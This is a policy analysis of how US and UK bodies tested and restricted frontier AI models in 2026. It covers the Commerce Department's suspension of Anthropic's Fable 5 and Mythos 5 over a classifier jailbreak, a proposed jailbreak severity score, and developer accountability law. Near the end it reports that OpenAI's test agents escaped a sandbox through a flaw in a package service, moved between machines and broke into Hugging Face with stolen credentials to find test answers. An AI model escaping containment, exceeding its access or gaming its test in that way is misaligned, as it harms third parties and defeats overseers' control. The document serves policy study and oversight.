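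OpenAI's announcements on 1 and 3 September explained Astra's limits by citing the company's own framework and mentioned no government request. This is some evidence that there was no request like the one in June, since OpenAI had disclosed and criticised that one. It isn't proof, because Altman had discussed upcoming models at the White House in late July and the government's testing framework was secret. UK AISI had also tested Astra's conduct before release, and its findings may have influenced OpenAI without any formal request.

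Both cases come from one company. They don't show what Google agreed to for Gemini 4, Anthropic for Claude Fable 5.2 or Meta for Muse Wonder, or whether any government asked those companies for changes. Meta's position may differ, because it was not among the five developers whose agreements with CAISI were public by May 2026.

### What gives each side bargaining power

A developer under pressure to meet a launch date may accept a mitigation it considers unnecessary if arguing would take longer than complying. In the week that GPT-5.6 became generally available, Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models, and OpenAI was competing with Anthropic to have the most powerful model. OpenAI said it accepted the preview for the sake of speed.

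The developer chooses when to show officials the model. If it arrives shortly before the planned launch, testers have little time to find problems, and officials who want a delay must justify holding up a product that customers already expect. A long delay would also work against the administration's goal of keeping American companies ahead of their foreign rivals.

Officials and the company can each bargain with information the other lacks. Officials have classified knowledge of weapons, software flaws and foreign hackers that the company can't buy, and they can use it to show that a safeguard fails in a way the company's own testers would have missed. The company controls access to the unreleased model and employs the people who understand it best, so officials depend on its cooperation. In July, for example, OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington during CAISI's tests. This dependence limits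 how hard officials can push for mitigations, because a company that regrets sharing a model early may share the next one later or not at all.

Government contracts could work the same way. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reports that the Defense Department planned to add OpenAI's models to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and that OpenAI had agreed in August 2025 to cut the price of ChatGPT for federal agencies. A company with such deals has a reason to keep officials happy, while the agencies want the newest models and lose out if a release stalls. No public evidence connects these contracts to the talks about GPT-5.6, so they show only that the leverage existed.

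The possibility that the government would force OpenAI to comply probably mattered more. Two weeks before the preview began, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating over safeguards. Even if nobody had made a threat, OpenAI could see that refusing a request might lead to an order, and that having 20 customers was better than having none.

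Critics argue that this makes the voluntary system a licensing system in practice. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency." Other critics told Roytburg and Nolan that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. The administration responds that testing and meetings are voluntary and that companies decide when to release their models.

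The criticism fits the June preview better than the September launch. In June, officials had a say over individual customers under unpublished rules, and Astra's release shows no public sign of the same control. But even in June, OpenAI openly criticised the process and got its general release in less than two weeks. The government had enough leverage to slow the company down, but there is no evidence that officials used it to make OpenAI accept a lasting restriction it opposed.

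UK AISI has to rely instead on finding jailbreaks that developers want to know about and on its ability to publish what it finds. A developer that ignores a serious weakness therefore risks having to explain that decision in public. This pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety.

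## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last of its controls 18 days later. The two sides still disagree about how dangerous the problem was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

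### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public in its launch post of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

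Only Fable's safeguards therefore kept the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach harmless material before anything dangerous. Much of the later argument was about whether Amazon's researchers had got past this margin.

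### What governments had tested before the release

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nearly all the public detail about the governments' testing comes from UK AISI, whose findings appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

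UK AISI tested the hacking ability of early versions of Mythos 5 and found it similar to that of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. On a harder network with some basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23, as far as any model had got.

The institute also attacked the final version of Fable's safeguards. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. UK AISI described these as interim results from a compressed testing period and was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

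The American testing is harder to trace. The system card names no US agency in its account of the cyber tests, although it mentions an unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks on the final safeguards and got no harmful answers. Anthropic later said that CAISI had tested the original safeguards, but did not say when.

It is also unclear what officials had agreed to. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and that nobody had objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Neither article names an official who gave that approval.

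Nothing published shows that the test results had reached the officials who acted on 12 June. One reason may be that no single body was responsible for passing them on. Executive Order 14409 had split the testing among several agencies, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out.

Officials could have read UK AISI's results in the system card from 9 June. Those results were arguably more worrying than Amazon's, because the British testers had got answers to openly offensive requests. Yet the administration's public explanations centred on Amazon's report.

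### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards within days of the launch and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026), who spoke to two sources familiar with Amazon, give this account in *The week that changed AI*. The sources said Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

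On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without giving details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

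Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter that day asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The first round of talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without an agreement.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

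### The two accounts

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the administration, gave the government's side in a post on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak of the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the weakness allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

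Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its statement of 12 June, the company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release a new model if officials recalled models over findings like this.

The later evidence on how serious the weakness was favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of code in Amazon's report that showed how to exploit a flaw.

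Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work. Other researchers can't check her assessment because Amazon's report is still not public, but the administration has published nothing to contradict her.

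The comparison shows that Amazon's results were unremarkable, but someone else might have used the same technique to get worse ones. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. To be sure of that, testers would have to spend time trying to extend the technique, and Anthropic hasn't said how long anyone spent on this.

Anthropic's first statement also left out the code for exploiting one of the flaws. It mentioned only that flaws had been discovered, and the company did not mention the code until its account 18 days later. The June statement said that nobody had told Anthropic of a "concerning" jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's interim findings, unless Anthropic meant only reports received since the launch.

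Fable stayed online until the letter arrived, so Anthropic did not withdraw it when officials first asked. According to Bove, Politico also reported that Amodei resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily.

It is much less certain whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was "we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused. Both sources are anonymous, and there is no public record of the calls. Anthropic trained a fix for the reported technique within the next 18 days, which shows that it was able to do so but not that it was willing to on 12 June.

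If the 90-minute deadline was as Anthropic's side described it, it weakens the charge of refusal. Anthropic could have switched the model off in that time, but it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier, so withdrawal was in practice the only way to meet the demand to "fix it or withdraw it".

An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic released Fable knowing a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic had acknowledged this at the launch, but every other frontier model on the market can be jailbroken too. The complaint is valid only if Fable's hidden abilities were so much more dangerous than other models' that it needed a higher standard. Officials believed they were, and told Axios that no other model passed the bar that Mythos had set.

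### Other reasons for the order

Some of Anthropic's supporters suspected that the order was part of an older dispute. The Defense Department had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. After the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court.

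A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated" and that the government's "hands were tied". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this harder to believe by publicly celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, but there is no evidence that he took part in the decision. Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which suggests that they were worried about powerful models in general. But they treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before release rather than issuing an order after it.

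Another explanation is a dispute over who had access to Mythos. In the spring, officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the dispute damaged trust in Anthropic, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly ended the telecommunications company's access when officials asked.

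This would explain why Mythos 5 was suspended too. The weakness in Fable's classifiers doesn't explain that, because Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards to bypass and only vetted partners could use it. Doubts about who those partners were would be a reason to cut off their access, and would fit an order about foreign nationals. The Amazon report may have given some officials an opportunity to impose controls they already wanted.

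### The legal basis

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment a general rule would need. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

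The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The military-intelligence rule, a separate regulation, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

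The law firm Mayer Brown thought the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the rule concerns particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it against people of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* said that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

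The larger doubt is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule clearly applies to a foreign employee of Anthropic who handles the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and would let someone else run it. An ordinary user never receives the weights, because the model runs on Anthropic's computers and the user gets only the answers to their questions.

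The government's past positions support the doubters. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a "release". In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Congress would hardly need if the department already had that power.

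The department has two plausible replies. One is that a foreign laboratory could extract part of a model's ability without touching the weights, through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the source code from it. The essay argues that if that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer one either.

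The other reply, which Rozenshtein suggested, is that some of the models' answers could be controlled technology. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain items, which might include tools for cyberattacks. But this argument would support blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers, which the two sides dispute. The letter also put controls on the models and didn't mention particular answers.

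Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He said it might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, since courts have treated published computer code as speech. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a separate letter whether the department had followed the consultation and notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

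### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was "integral" to its product, and that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

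No court seems to have ruled on whether the order was legal. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so it can argue that the case is moot because there is nothing left for the court to stop. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the government could do the same thing again. Legion could point to Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. Until a court decides, the Commerce Department can threaten another developer with the same kind of letter, and the developer won't know whether a court would uphold it.

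### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It said the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, as it did before. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday programming, but didn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted this drawback in June, when she argued that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders.

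The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not the partial jailbreaks that UK AISI had found by other means. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its view weakens the case for the shutdown. But CAISI hasn't published its assessment, so the public has only Anthropic's summary.

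The government has said even less about why it was satisfied. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with officials on standards and releases, but gave no details. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear which changes had met the department's concerns when the controls ended.

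In its post of 30 June, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards. Its own staff will work alongside the testers.
- **Information sharing.** It will quickly investigate serious jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also take part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
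- **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing that all frontier developers could use.

The promise to share new safeguards is probably the most useful, because officials could then check a repair themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. The other commitments are harder to hold Anthropic to, because the post doesn't specify how many days of early access testers will get, how soon Anthropic must report a jailbreak or how much computing power it will provide. The post also describes some of the commitments as continuing work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic and the government may have agreed on firmer terms privately,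 but neither has published an agreement.

### A score for jailbreaks

The two sides had no shared way to decide how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore proposed a score, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four parts, and a higher rating on any of them means a worse jailbreak:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker models.
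- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks that the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily somebody else could find or obtain the technique.

The June proposal gives no numbers or weights, and neither side has published a score for Amazon's bypass. The ratings below are estimates based on what each side and its supporters have said.

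| Part of the score | On Anthropic's account | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low, because weaker public models produced the same results | High, because it made a cyber weapon usable |
| Breadth | Low, because it unlocked one narrow kind of work | Probably high, because it opened a way to Mythos's abilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | Probably low, because people had to do part of the work by hand | Unclear, since officials have given no details |
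| Discoverability | Moderate or high, because the bypass was simple | High, because foreign adversaries could find it too |

The last row is awkward for Anthropic. Its officials tried to reassure the government by saying the bypass was relatively simple, but a simple technique is easier for others to find and so should get a higher discoverability rating. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned similarly, concluding that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable, so could foreign adversaries.

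The main disagreement is over capability gain. If weaker models can do the same work, the number of people who find the bypass matters little, because they could use those models instead. Capability gain is also the easiest part to test. Government testers could have run Amazon's tasks on GPT-5.5 and a few other public models, probably within a day or two, before anyone decided on a shutdown. Testing breadth would take longer, because testers would have to try the technique on many other tasks.

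The score has weaknesses. Anthropic proposed it just after a dispute in which its best argument was low capability gain, and capability gain is the first item on the score's list. The proposal doesn't settle who assigns the score when the developer and the government disagree, or what rating would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, but officials would reasonably want to act well before that point.

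### What the episode did to the voluntary system

Anthropic had taken part in voluntary testing and told officials when it would release Fable, but it still received an order three days after the launch. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had made clear beforehand that Fable would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409. Officials later complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. But the executive order is voluntary and its framework did not exist yet, so officials were holding Anthropic to expectations that nobody had written down.

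As with the GPT-5.6 preview, critics argued that the government was in effect licensing models. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, wrote that the government "just doesn't want to admit it". One person familiar with the events told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House. Anthropic's conduct when the controls ended partly supports this view. As of 30 June, it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government before expanding their access.

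There is a good case for giving the government some emergency power like this. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that gave anyone Mythos's full hacking capabilities, officials could not have waited months for a new rule, and a developer with a valuable product on sale might have been slow to withdraw it. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The June episode supports having such a power, but it is weaker evidence that Fable was an emergency.

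Export law was a poor tool because it restricts access by nationality, not by what users do with a model. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a hospital's security team in Canada lost access. Anthropic could not verify nationality, so American defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

The unpredictability may also have harmed the government's interests. In a letter of 3 August published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators warned that customers who fear another sudden shutdown may choose Chinese models instead. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, although other factors could have caused the rise.

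The senators accepted that officials may have had real security concerns. They asked what notice a company would get in future, how it could contest the evidence, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked what law allows officials to informally request changes to a model while threatening export controls, and how the government records such requests. Without that record, the next developer can't learn from Anthropic's settlement how strong its safeguards need to be.

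## Who is answerable when mitigations are voluntary

As of December 2026, no American or British law requires an AI developer to act on a finding from a government test, or to disclose that it chose not to. The US Commerce Department can force a suspension through export controls, and the European Union can order changes to a model. Otherwise, a developer that refuses a mitigation, or whose mitigation fails, can be held responsible only if somebody can use a more general law against it, usually after harm has happened.

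Responsibility depends on where the process broke down. The developer may have skipped the government's test, never received its findings, declined to make a change, or made one that failed.

### No test took place

The developer usually decides whether a government body tests a model before release, because it controls the unreleased model. Officials may share the blame when no test happens. For a time the Trump administration asked American companies not to give new models to UK AISI, and CAISI's small budget limits how many models it can examine. If a system card mentions no government test, an outsider can't tell whether the developer refused, the testers were busy, or a test took place and the developer left it out.

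The testing agreements are voluntary and unpublished, so they offer little help in establishing who is answerable. The most direct American duty comes from California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to do so. When they release a model, they must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

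Developers can put the report that SB 53 requires in a system card, so the law has made part of a once-voluntary document compulsory. But a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider was involved in testing. The law also doesn't distinguish between a government institute and a private company hired by the developer.

Legislators also considered requiring independent audits. A draft of SB 53 analysed by the California State Assembly required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lost a similar requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit with a law of 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits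 start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that they check whether a company follows its own standards. An auditor could therefore object to a missing government test only if the company had promised one.

The EU's powers are stronger. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation under the AI Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations that include a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* So a developer that sells in Europe can't keep testers out indefinitely. However, the Act mainly covers models that are already on the market, so the Commission may not get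 access to a model until after its release.

Government buyers could require a test before they buy a model. California set up a certification scheme for its AI vendors in the spring of 2026, and Ropes & Gray expects such standards to influence the wider market even though the scheme covers only companies that sell to the state. Federal agencies could put similar terms in their contracts, but they also want the newest models. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department used its buying power to seek fewer restrictions on how a model could be used.

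### A finding never reached the developer

If officials withhold a test result, they are responsible, and the developer may have done nothing wrong. The testers and the agencies that received the result may be the only ones who know about it. No such case is public, but that offers little reassurance because a withheld finding would normally stay hidden.

Under Executive Order 14409, agencies must share their assessments "as appropriate", but developers have no right to enforce this in court. SB 53 can't require agencies to share them because its duties fall on companies. Its whistleblower protections cover developers' risk staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but not CAISI's staff. Federal law protects many government employees who report a danger to public safety, although they can't lawfully give classified results to the press.

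If the National Security Agency learned of a jailbreak but didn't tell the developer, and criminals later used it against a hospital, the hospital would struggle to win damages from the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence suits against the United States but excludes decisions that involve official discretion. An instruction to share results "as appropriate" gives officials wide discretion. English courts are also reluctant to make public bodies pay for failing to prevent harm by someone else.

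The company's legal position changes if one of its cleared employees received the warning but couldn't pass the details to the engineers. Courts often treat a company as knowing what its staff learn in their jobs. The company might then be legally aware of a weakness that most of its engineers weren't cleared to read about.

### The developer declined the mitigation

A developer can have a good reason to refuse a change. The testers may be mistaken, or the change may block so much legitimate work that it would do more harm than good. But a developer that refuses for a bad reason can usually keep that reason between itself and the testers. The public finds out only if one of them publishes it or an employee speaks out.

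The document most likely to bind a developer is its own framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that ignores a government finding could be breaking the law if its framework commits it to fix every serious weakness before release, but probably isn't if the framework leaves the decision to a committee of executives. The company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

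In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the test for whether it applied.

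SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose that it declined a recommendation. The developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results, but this would cover a government test only if the test was part of those assessments. The law's ban on misleading statements may be more useful. A company that praised its safeguards while concealing a government finding that they failed could be violating that ban, unless its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

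Secrecy could still defeat the claim. Developers may remove information from their published reports to protect trade secrets or national security, though they must keep the full version for five years. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A confidentiality clause in a CAISI agreement might therefore override the duty to disclose, if a court accepted that the agreement was a contract. Outsiders cannot judge whether it would without reading the agreement.

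The RAISE Act adds little on this point. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act sets higher penalties for later violations, up to $3 million, and creates an oversight office that can add reporting rules. In principle, the office could require developers to report refusals. The act gives private citizens no right to sue.

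Only the EU can directly require a developer to act on a finding. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can require corrective or risk-mitigation measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission would have to reach its own conclusion, and a developer couldn't lawfully give it a classified American result to help.

| Instrument | Does it require outside testing? | Must the developer act on a government finding? | Must it disclose a refusal? |
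|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with CAISI and UK AISI | No, they are voluntary | No | No known duty |
| Developer's own framework | Only if the developer promises it | Only if the developer promises it | Only if the developer promises it |
| System card | No, but it may contain the report SB 53 requires | No | No, but it must not mislead |
| SB 53 | No, only a report on outsiders' involvement | Only if the framework requires it | No |
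| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | No, but the new office may add rules |
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | A yearly audit, not a test of the model | Only if the framework requires it | Not directly, but an auditor may find it |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand access | Yes, if the Commission orders the change | The Commission can demand documents |
| Consumer protection and negligence law | No | No, but ignoring it may count against the company | No, but hiding it may mislead customers |
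| Procurement | If the contract requires it | If the contract requires it | If the contract requires it |

### The mitigation was adopted and failed

Responsibility is most widely shared when a safeguard fails. The developer designed it, testers may have passed it, and officials may have pressed for a release plan that relied on it. The victim or the attacker may learn of the failure before any of them.

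SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and the RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. But the definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a jailbreak to steal $200 million and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it.

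Victims and state attorneys general can still sue under older laws. A plaintiff claiming negligence normally has to show that the company owed someone reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused harm it should have foreseen. Consumer protection law covers unfair practices and misleading promises. Florida used both in a ten-count suit against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, along with claims of strict liability (responsibility without proof of carelessness) and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in is closer to the problem of failed safeguards.

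### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and ran them in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be isolated. Its only connection to the outside was through a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials among other methods, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test.

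About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI did not notice until well after it was stopped, according to a Reuters report relayed in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

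SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report any of this, since nobody died or was injured. KQED also reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the law excludes a model's deception of its developer only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a state lawyer could argue that the escape was reportable if the agents deceived OpenAI's monitors and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

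Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

### California's suit

On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the whole community shares. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes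 and constant monitoring.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident, and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI had also said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems.

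The argument that the whole industry has this problem could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal. It could also hurt the company, because a danger that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on 12 November, which avoided the charge of singling out one company. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer law as Bonta's suit.

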